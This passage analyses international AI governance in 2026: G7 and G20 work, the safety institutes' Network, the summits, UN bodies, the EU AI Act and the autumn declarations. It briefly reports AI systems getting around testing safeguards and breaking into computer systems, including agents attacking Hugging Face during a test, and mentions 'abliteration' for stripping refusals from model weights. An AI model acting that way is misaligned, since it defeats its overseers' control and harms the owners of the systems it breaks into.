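The governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. They would also have to reassure companies, which have little reason to volunteer an account that could be used against them in court. As the three authors note, it remains disputed whether the developer, the deployer or the operator is liable when an agent causes harm. Aviation authorities address a similar problem partly by protecting people who report their own mistakes, and the G7 could consider similar protection for AI. Even then,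 a system confined to the G7 would miss incidents in most of the world unless it shared warnings with other countries.

The leaders took up neither of the essay's proposals in their Evian texts, but the ministers did discuss incidents in October. This suggests that the proposal on incidents has better prospects than the one on mutual recognition.

#### A larger Network, and a place in the G20

In June 2025, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies, urged the G7 governments to use and expand the Network. Eighteen months later the Network still has ten members. Germany and Italy would be the easiest additions, since both signed the founding statement in Seoul and belong to the G7. Adding countries that have no testing staff would help less unless the existing members shared more of the work.

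The British government may be best placed to bring the Network's work to a wider group of countries. It coordinates the Network in 2026 and chairs the G20 in 2027, when it wants to put international AI standards on the agenda, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The Network's advice on testing would be a sensible place to start, because it is technical and doesn't commit any country to creating a new regulator.

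Britain would still need the agreement of the United States, which prefers industry-led standards, and of China, which wants standards set mainly through the UN. The result could easily be as general as the 2019 principles. The Paris Declaration had fewer and more willing signatories, yet the French safety organisation CeSIA still complained that it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

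## Which other international processes cover the same ground?

Governments also negotiate about AI at a series of global summits, at the United Nations and in the Council of Europe, and the EU has an AI law backed by fines. In the autumn of 2026, two overlapping groups of leaders issued declarations on frontier models, one in New York and one in Paris. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or loosely defined principles. Both new declarations fit that description.

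| Process | What it produces | Who takes part | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A declaration every year or so | From 28 to more than 80 governments, plus companies | G7 and G20 principles |
| Seoul company commitments | Companies' own safety policies | AI developers, including a Chinese one | Hiroshima code |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of the research | Scientists, with advisers chosen by governments | G7 lists of risks |
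| UN scientific panel | A regular report | 40 experts | International AI Safety Report |
| UN Global Dialogue | A yearly meeting | All UN members | G20 discussions |
| Council of Europe convention | A treaty | European and some other governments | The G20's 2019 principles |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Legal duties and fines | Companies that offer models in the EU | Hiroshima code, OECD reports, institutes' tests |

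### The AI summits

The British government started the series of summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration with the EU. They were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, Computer Weekly reported. The G7 had named similar dangers in the Hiroshima code two days before the summit opened, so the main novelty was that China agreed.

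The Seoul summit of May 2024 had more lasting results, including the Network. According to a UK government press release, the leaders gave the institutes the job of sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". But the Network's joint work so far has been mostly about methods, and it still has no joint system for incidents.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement at Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the signatories, who include all seven G7 governments as well as India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which are in the G20 but not in the Network. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described this as a plan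 to set "red lines", but noted that the statement lacked specifics. The ministers named factors to consider, such as a model's capabilities and safeguards, but neither they nor the next summit settled how much capability would be too much.

That summit took place in Paris in February 2025, and its hosts put less emphasis on safety. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries, including China, called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not join them. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 emphasized access to AI and its uses for development, much as the G20 had under India, Brazil and South Africa. More than 80 governments, this time including the United States, endorsed the result. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, was unimpressed. The "chakras" in the title of its *Sept chakras et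 zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") were the Indian hosts' name for the summit's seven themes. Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

#### What the companies promised at Seoul

At Seoul, sixteen AI companies, later joined by a few more, each agreed to publish a policy stating the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In a UK government press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed this as a commitment to halt extremely risky models until companies could make them safe.

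The Hiroshima code also calls on developers to test for dangers and publish their policies, so the two overlap considerably. But the G7 never named a condition under which a developer should stop. The Seoul commitments also reached companies that the G7's reporting framework has not. Meta and xAI signed, although neither has submitted a Hiroshima report. The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed too, and the US centre has since assessed its GLM-5.2 model. The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own limit.

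### The scientific reports and the UN

The International AI Safety Report also grew out of the Bletchley summit. Bengio's team of about 100 experts, working with staff from the British institute, published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report reviews research on what general-purpose models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The team does not test models itself, so it relies partly on the institutes' published results.

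In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so two international groups of scientists now summarise much of the same research. The UN panel has a broader remit, including AI's social and economic effects, and every UN member could vote on its appointments. The United States voted against them.

The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, and scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue covers subjects similar to the G20's but is also open to the many countries outside the G20. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can require a company to do anything.

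### A treaty and a law

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU have all signed, so it nominally covers the whole G7. Much of its content, such as transparency and accountability, also appears in the G20's 2019 principles, but the convention legally binds countries that ratify it. It has two large gaps for anyone worried about frontier models. Governments can exempt activities that protect national security, and they have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies.

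The EU AI Act is much more demanding. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties correspond closely to Actions 1, 2, 3 and 6 of the Hiroshima code, but the AI Office can investigate developers and fine them.

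The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional, but following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it meets the law's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Even under the code, companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge those criteria.

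### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published a short statement on frontier models. Their immediate concern was that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes how quickly the coalition formed. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney of Canada, who agreed within ten minutes. Leaders and their aides told the Journal they considered the United States reluctant to address the risks. Carney had also proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms, which recalls the comparison with the Financial Stability Board made at Evian.

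#### What the leaders asked for

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the original signatories. The leaders addressed a different request to each of three groups:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
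- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

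The request to companies goes beyond the Hiroshima code, in which the G7 only recommended independent testing. But a company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring it. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story, accurately reported that the leaders urged binding measures, though their statement is not itself binding.

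The requested shared incident reports would fill the gap that the G7 and the Network have both left. The proposed institution would overlap with the safety institutes if it ran its own tests, but "enable verification" could also mean that it would use the institutes' tests. The leaders named no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what would trigger a meeting.

#### Who signed

Published counts of the signatories differ. The original list has 22 names, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. It covers 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

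A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined by then or the total included Finland twice.

France was not an original signatory. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, published on 23 September, called its absence particularly visible because Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had joined, but cautioned that not signing was different from opposing the idea. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit France or any other EU member. The statement stayed open to other leaders, so a later list could include France, though not as an original signatory. Macron was working on a separate initiative at the time. That week, his government had asked the UN Security Council to take up AI and security, and his declaration followed in November.

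The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and South Korea had not signed either. The signatories therefore governed few of the leading developers, but they included Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the head of the EU's executive. All four countries and the EU belong to the G20 and had accepted the Carolina Principles less than three weeks earlier. They evidently did not think that accepting the principles ruled out an international body.

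### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

AI was the main topic at the UN that week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for strict limits on AI, summarises the main events. On the day of the Call, the UN scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", citing AI agents' attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

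On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Altman had proposed similar standards to the G7 leaders in June. The Council had discussed AI as early as July 2023, when an Anthropic co-founder briefed it, although Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, presents its work on the subject as unprecedented. The company heads had more to explain in September, after a summer of break-ins.

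The Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, which neither the G7 nor the G20 can do. It is unlikely to use that power to regulate frontier models while the United States, which has a veto, rejects international control. China, by contrast, does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). However, it had not signed the Call, which proposed that the UN explore such oversight.

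Aguirre, the institute's president, argued that countries should act without waiting for international agreement. He wanted each country to license AI developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the most dangerous development and bar companies that do not comply from its market. The last measure could work for a large market such as the EU, but a small country acting alone would have much less influence over an American developer.

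### The Paris Call for AI safety and security

Macron hosted about 50 government leaders, AI executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The resulting declaration, which the Dutch government calls the Paris Declaration, has three commitments. The signatories cite the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council session and the Call for Control as groundwork, but do not mention the G20.

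#### A common framework for evaluating models

The first commitment is for governments, researchers and companies to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models. The main concerns are misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of growing autonomy, including loss of control.

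This promise is the most important in the declaration because it could give the safety institutes the agreed risk model they still lack. It goes further than the G7 digital ministers' promise in May to discuss how risk assessment frameworks compare.

But the signatories have only promised to build the framework. They did not say who will write it, when it is due, whether it will contain limits or which existing framework it will start from. The obvious candidates include the EU code of practice, the companies' Seoul policies and the Hiroshima code, and the choice would greatly affect how strict the result is.

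The signatories give the institutes a supporting role through the Network, whose methods and results they want to reach "countries across different regions". That matters for countries with no institute of their own. The promised public repository could also help those countries, since the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results as its possible contents. The Hiroshima process gets no new task. It appears only in the list of earlier work, with no mention of the OECD's reporting framework.

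#### Responsibility and shutdown

Under the second commitment, everyone involved is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. Existing law provides such standards in the EU, but where a country has none, there is nothing to comply with until its government adopts some. Policymakers also recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

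Developers made more specific promises. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, as they should already be doing under the Hiroshima code. They will also support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could argue that this is its existing practice. The Call for Control was much firmer on independent testing.

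The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is newer. It calls for developers to be able to restrict, pause or stop the model operations they control, even during training and internal use. It is similar to the shutdown duty that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had wanted from the G7, but it is voluntary rather than legally binding. It cannot cover copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. The signatories partly acknowledged this problem by mentioning "abliteration", a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They agreed that addressing the risk was important but did not say how to do it.

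They also supported continuous monitoring of new capabilities, demanding internal red-teaming and reporting lines that protect a company's own researchers.

#### Incidents and warnings

The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and develop early warning systems. The signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents, so that one rated "serious" in Canada would get the same rating in Japan. They also want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and warning signs of serious harm. This information could pass between governments, between companies, or between governments and companies.

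If the signatories do this, it will be the clearest advance on what the G7 has agreed. But the wording gets weaker as it gets closer to an actual system. The signatories only "recognize the value" of improving existing arrangements and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so they could still decide that it would not.

Governments were more definite about whistleblowers, promising secure and confidential channels for employees and others to raise reasonable concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. These channels could matter for the whole declaration, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company has left something out of a report.

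#### Which governments and companies signed

The list changed within a day. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and said more could join. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine governments.

The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why. The Canadian list also includes four civil society organisations, among them SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero.

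The text also differs slightly. The Canadian version describes an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, so the Canadians probably published a slightly earlier draft. Verification is an important addition, but none of the three commitments explains who would do it.

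The United States did not sign. Stanciuc reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, and that Google, Meta and China had not signed either. Macron wrote that evening that "everyone" had made commitments on the three priorities, which was an overstatement because some participants had not signed. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* also relays his claim that participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models, but in the text the signatories agreed to publish only non-sensitive findings.

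The September and November declarations attracted surprisingly different governments. Canada is the only member of the G7 or the Network on both lists.

| G7 or Network member | Call for Control, original list | Paris Call, list of 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| European Union | Through the Commission's president | No |
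| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | No |
| Italy, South Korea, United States | No | No |

Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway also signed both. Some governments may have signed only one for reasons of timing or diplomacy, since the declarations have much in common. Signing only the November declaration would mainly let a government avoid the September text's demand for mandatory testing and its possible UN institution.

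#### Why CeSIA says it lacks teeth

CeSIA's criticism, which Stanciuc reported, fits a position it had held for some time. CeSIA (2025) announced a "Global Call" for an international agreement on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would ban. It argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders. In its newsletter, CeSIA proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes nuclear safety standards and sends missions to inspect and evaluate. Such a body could check whether countries and companies respected the red lines. CeSIA wrote that voluntary principles were bound to be neglected, circumvented or ignored.

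The Paris Call falls well short of that standard. It bans no capabilities, provides for no inspector, and sets no deadlines or penalties. A company that signed it and then released a dangerous model would have broken its word, but that might be hard to show because so many of the promises are qualified by "appropriate".

France could reply that an agency with inspectors is of limited use without the United States and China, and that neither would sign even a voluntary text. That explains the lack of inspectors better than the lack of limits, because the nine governments and nine companies could have agreed on a few capabilities that would require a pause and applied those limits only to themselves. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere had set a precedent at Seoul, where each promised to set such limits individually.

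For models offered in the EU, the AI Act already requires much of the documentation, testing and incident reporting that the companies promised in Paris. The declaration may still have some value in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which have no equivalent law.

### More pledges in December

Within a month, companies had another set of principles to sign, the Dumfries House Principles. Talks on them began after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations, drafted the text. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that had agreed to the ten principles, which are meant to guide "human-centred" development.

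The British initiative included Google and Nvidia, two important companies that had not signed Macron's Paris Call. It may also help the British government in 2027. Stanciuc reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's G20 presidency, which would require the support of governments that signed neither of the autumn declarations.

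## Does the overlap do harm, and what would reduce it?

The overlap between the G7, the G20, the safety institutes and the other processes takes up officials' and companies' time, though nobody seems to have measured how much. There is little evidence that it does serious harm. The two recent texts that look most contradictory, the G20's Carolina Principles and the Call for Control, are mostly compatible. Having several forums has also let governments keep working when the United States stayed away from one of them. A more troubling effect is that a government can raise AI issues in whichever forum is most likely to agree with it, or delay a decision at home because talks are going on abroad.

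### What researchers know about overlapping institutions

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor (2004) introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* to describe partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject without any ranking above the others. They studied the ownership of crop plants' genes, which trade, patent, farming and conservation bodies all had some claim to regulate. AI governance fits the definition well, since the G20 cannot overrule the G7 and neither can give orders to the Network.

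Forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the answer one wants, is one of the better documented effects of overlap. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) examines how governments choose between regional trade bodies and the World Trade Organization (WTO). In one case, the United States challenged Canada's protection of its own magazines. The North American trade agreement exempted cultural industries, so the United States went to the WTO, which had no such exemption, and won. Busch argues that governments also consider where a ruling would be most useful to them in later disputes.

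Election monitoring is a closer parallel to AI testing, because several organisations examine the same thing and publish their verdicts. In *The More the Merrier?*, Kelley (2009) found that monitors strengthen one another's credibility when they agree and can sometimes get around a stalemate in another organisation. But they also contradict one another, and a government that expects criticism can invite friendlier monitors.

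Whether overlap is good or bad on balance is much less settled. Drezner (2009), in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, argues that overlap favours powerful states, which have the lawyers and diplomats to follow every forum. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argue that loosely connected institutions can be more flexible than one comprehensive regime. Both papers rely mainly on theory and selected cases, and neither measured whether a subject with six forums is better governed than a subject with one.

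Research on overlap in AI governance consists almost entirely of argument. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared one central body with many. They were writing three years before the first AI safety institute opened, so they could only reason by analogy with other international regimes. They thought a central body would be more efficient and have more political power but could be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, considered a strong new institution unrealistic and recommended better coordination between existing ones. Researchers have more to study now, but the record still covers only three years of voluntary texts.

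### What the overlap costs

#### Officials' time

The calendar is crowded. In the seven weeks from 21 September to 9 November 2026, a government following frontier AI might have dealt with the Call for Control, a Security Council meeting, meetings of G7 finance and digital ministers, and the Paris Call.

The burden of this overlap should fall most heavily on small and poorer countries. Kenya takes part in several of these processes, but its institute has no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises. The published accounts don't explain why, and a lack of direct access to the models is at least as likely a reason as the demands of diplomacy. There seem to be no public figures on how many officials any government assigns to these processes.

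Model testers' time is probably scarcer than diplomats' time. The British institute tests models, coordinates the Network and has briefed the prime minister on the risks. It is now preparing international standards for the G20 to discuss. It can probably manage this because it is relatively well funded, but the US centre would find it much harder.

#### Companies' paperwork

A developer that sells in Europe may describe its safety testing in its documents for the EU, in its Hiroshima report and in the policy it promised at Seoul. Bogen and colleagues considered the Hiroshima framework a complement to other schemes because it covers how a whole organisation manages risk, but they recommended that the OECD explain where it fits among them to reduce duplication.

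Large companies seem to cope by linking to documents they have already published. This takes them little work, but readers have to find the answers themselves. Smaller firms have fewer documents to link to and fewer people to write new ones.

Some first-round participants have not reported again, perhaps because of fatigue or because they got little in return the first time. The OECD could ask participants how many hours each form takes, which would help to settle the question.

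#### Forum shopping

Governments choose the forums that suit their aims on AI, and they do so fairly openly. Geo News reported that the United States used its G20 presidency to press for a hands-off approach. China wants standards set mainly through the UN. France moved its ideas on frontier models from the G7 to its own declaration, which the United States did not sign.

The American G20 presidency also supports Drezner's view that powerful states gain most. According to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. G20 Presidency*, Washington removed climate change, debt, development, inequality and sustainability from the agenda. It also decided who attended, and South Africa was the only member absent from the first meeting of the leaders' representatives, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *S'Africa absent as U.S. hosts first G20 Sherpa meeting*.

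However, a government gains less from forum shopping when the result is a voluntary text than when it is a trade ruling. Canada had to withdraw its measures when it lost the magazine case, but the Carolina Principles don't require any government to change anything.

#### Contradictory commitments

The Carolina Principles and the Call for Control came out 19 days apart. Ministers in Chapel Hill favoured existing rules, faster adoption and national sovereignty, while the leaders who signed the Call wanted mandatory tests and perhaps an international institution.

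Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the EU backed both, the EU through the president of the European Commission. South Africa signed the Call but was not at Chapel Hill. Seven other EU countries signed the Call (Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain), although only the EU represented them in the G20. The list may have grown, because Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries supporting it by 25 September, up from 20 when the Call was published.

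| Subject | Carolina Principles | Call for Control | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rules | Only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot address | Mandatory testing before release | No, if a government considers frontier models novel |
| Standards | Voluntary, industry-led, or from international standards organisations | Common standards coordinated by governments | Partly, over who writes them |
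| Incidents | Voluntary sharing of knowledge | Shared reports of serious incidents | No |
| Delay | Consider the cost of late adoption | Give independent evaluators enough access | Only when testing holds up a release |
| International bodies | Preserve sovereignty, but allow international discussions | Explore creating an institution | Not while governments are only exploring |

A government could therefore keep both sets of commitments. It could require tests of frontier models on the grounds that no existing law covers them, let companies choose how to meet the requirement, and take part in UN talks. The G20 ministers included international standards among those governments should promote. Kratsios, one of the meeting's hosts, said the principles could work "within any legal system", according to IANS.

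The proposed institution would come into real conflict with the sovereignty clause in the principles if it gained the power to verify what happens inside a member's companies. There is already a difference of emphasis, since the ministers wrote in the G20 statement that countries should address systemic weaknesses in supply chains "through international collaboration", but wrote nothing similar about dangerous models.

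Some of the contrast between the two texts may exist because different people agreed to them. Trade, science and technology ministers negotiated in Chapel Hill, while the Call's signatories were mostly presidents and prime ministers. A trade ministry and a prime minister's office can easily want different things, whether or not their country takes part in international forums.

### What several forums make possible

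When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration anyway. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argued that in doing so they recognised that "global cooperation cannot wait for universal participation". South Africa had to hand over the presidency's documents to an official from the American embassy, according to its G20 Presidency's *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa's G20 Participation* (2025).

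A year later, South Africa could not attend the G20. It still had a say on frontier models because it could sign the Call for Control. After Washington dropped development from the G20's agenda, countries could still discuss AI and development at the New Delhi summit in February and the UN's Global Dialogue, scheduled for July. If the G20 had been the only forum, a single presidency could have stopped those discussions for a year.

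The Atlantic Council also claimed, more boldly, that norms are "sticky" once governments set them and that the United States risked having to accept other countries' rules. This has not held up well so far. Less than ten months after Johannesburg, ministers from nearly all the same governments adopted a text that followed American priorities and left out the UN. The Johannesburg declaration kept the subject on the agenda but did not bind the next presidency.

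Forums with different members can also do jobs that would be hard to combine in one forum. Bitter points out that the G7's work with AI companies excludes China, which puts its legitimacy in doubt. But governments are more likely to discuss with allies than with their main rivals how a model breaks into a network. The G20 and the UN include China and can agree general rules with it, but they are poor places to share the details of an attack.

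Small groups can also try out an idea before others adopt it. The G20 took its 2019 principles from the OECD, and three institutes tested one model in the Network's first exercise before nine joined the later ones. The same happened in finance, where G7 ministers set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999 and the G20 enlarged it into the Financial Stability Board ten years later.

The drawback is that governments rarely close a forum once its idea has moved elsewhere. The G7, for example, meant the Hiroshima code as a stopgap until governments wrote more lasting rules. The EU now has such rules, but European companies are still filling in the OECD's questionnaire on the code. Ideas can also lose precision as the group grows, because each new member has to accept them.

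### Do members keep their promises on AI?

If overlap made governments careless about their promises, they might keep fewer of them. The main sources of compliance figures are the G7 Research Group and the G20 Research Group, both at the University of Toronto.

After a summit, the analysts select some of the leaders' commitments and search public records for what each member has done about them. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The analysts average these scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

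| What the groups scored | Percentage | On the −1 to +1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| G7 average, 2025 commitments on AI, quantum and digital technology | 91 | +0.82 |
| United States, same commitments | 84 | +0.68 |
| G20 members, one 2023 commitment on AI | 100 | +1 |

Converting the scores to percentages makes members' records look better than they are. A government that started work on every commitment and finished none would average 0, which converts to 50 percent. Readers may take this to mean that the government kept half its promises.

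A more serious limitation is that the analysts score whether a member acted, not whether the summit caused the action. Most governments would have trained workers in AI and helped small firms adopt it without the Kananaskis summit. One training programme could also count towards both a G7 and a G20 promise, so two high scores may reflect a single policy. Researchers would need to compare members with similar non-member countries to find out whether the forums changed anything.

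The number of G7 commitments has also grown quickly. In *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, Scott counts 332 on these subjects since the G7 began, including 271 since 2016 and 70 in 2025. Counting them involves judgement, and Scott's figures imply at least 28 commitments on AI at the 2024 summit, while Kirton, who writes for the same research group, counted 25.

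The scores are therefore reasonable evidence that members do not ignore what they sign. They are not evidence that the promises were worth making.

### Would any of the proposed remedies work?

#### The OECD as a common hub

As a hub, the OECD would keep one list of what governments and companies have promised, match the terms that different processes use, and tell each new presidency what already exists. This would cost little and might stop a host government from announcing something that another host launched two years earlier.

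The obvious objection to the OECD is that China, India and Russia are not members. In 2019 China accepted principles drawn from an OECD text, so it may not object to the OECD itself, but it now prefers the UN. The OECD also works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, could limit what the hub does.

A hub would not verify anything either, but it could at least publish links to the institutes' results beside each company's report.

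#### One reporting form

Companies would prefer to answer each question once. One remedy is for several regimes to accept the same basic form and add their own questions where they need more. Bogen and colleagues recommend something similar within the Hiroshima framework, with a stable core of questions and modules that the OECD can update as the technology changes.

Using one reporting form for both the OECD and the EU's AI Office would be difficult. A false or missing answer to the AI Office can lead to a fine, while the OECD can at most remove a company from a web page. Developers also give the AI Office confidential information that they would not publish. If one form had to serve both purposes, lawyers would presumably write the public answers and make them even vaguer than they already are.

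It would be easier for companies to prepare the detailed European documents first and then reuse the parts that can be public. The American government would probably dislike this, since a European form would become the starting point everywhere. A common form also risks requiring only what the least demanding government will accept. The OECD could reduce that risk by keeping the shared part short and factual.

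#### A fixed division of labour

Political forums could decide which dangers matter and what governments will do about them, and the institutes could measure whether a model poses those dangers. This is roughly how the work divides already. Making this division official would mean that the G7 or the G20 regularly asked the Network for advice and had to respond to it.

The main difficulty is that no one has the authority to settle the division of work. Each presidency sets its own agenda, so if France makes an arrangement in 2026, the United States can drop it in 2027. The institutes are also not independent of their governments. If the G7 relied on them for evidence, it would lose the US centre's findings whenever the US government stopped the centre from publishing, as it did in June.

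Some decisions are also both scientific and political. Deciding how much hacking ability is too much for an AI model requires technical knowledge, but it also means deciding how much risk the public should bear. The institutes and ministers would need to set that limit together, because ministers acting alone might pick something that nobody can measure, and elected governments would be avoiding their responsibility if they left the choice to the institutes.

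#### A new international body

The Call for Control suggests an international institution, Carney proposes an AI counterpart to the Financial Stability Board, and CeSIA proposes one to the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three are versions of this remedy. Only a body of this kind could check developers' claims and decide when governments must act, two problems that the existing forums have not addressed.

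The White House opposes global governance of AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026), and China had not signed the Call. A body that included neither country would have little to inspect. It would also add another forum unless governments closed or merged existing ones, which they have shown no sign of doing. Cihon and colleagues' warning about locking in a bad design also applies, because a treaty written around today's models could be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

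Carney's version is the easiest to imagine. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members and relies on recommendations and peer review, so governments would give up less to join something like it. The board also grew out of an existing group, and the Network could develop in the same way if its members gave it a permanent staff and more countries joined. But the board's members had just been through a financial crisis when they created it, and they already had domestic regulators with legal powers. Most of the Network's members have had no comparable shock and have no institute that can compel a company to do anything.

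### Two presidencies in 2027

In 2027, the United States is due to chair the G7 and the United Kingdom is due to chair the G20. The two governments want nearly opposite things from international work on AI, so comparing the two groups' AI work that year should show how much the chair influences it.

#### The British plan

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that he told the UN Britain would work towards common global principles and standards to ensure transparency and access. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) cites a Politico report that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On the call that Macron chaired on 9 November, Burnham repeated the aim of advancing international standards,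 according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

The plan became more specific on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
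- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails on incidents and independent checks address gaps in the work of the G7 and the G20. The last guardrail is vague, and keeping AI away from bad actors would be hard to reconcile with the open-weight models that China promotes. None of the four limits what a model may be able to do.

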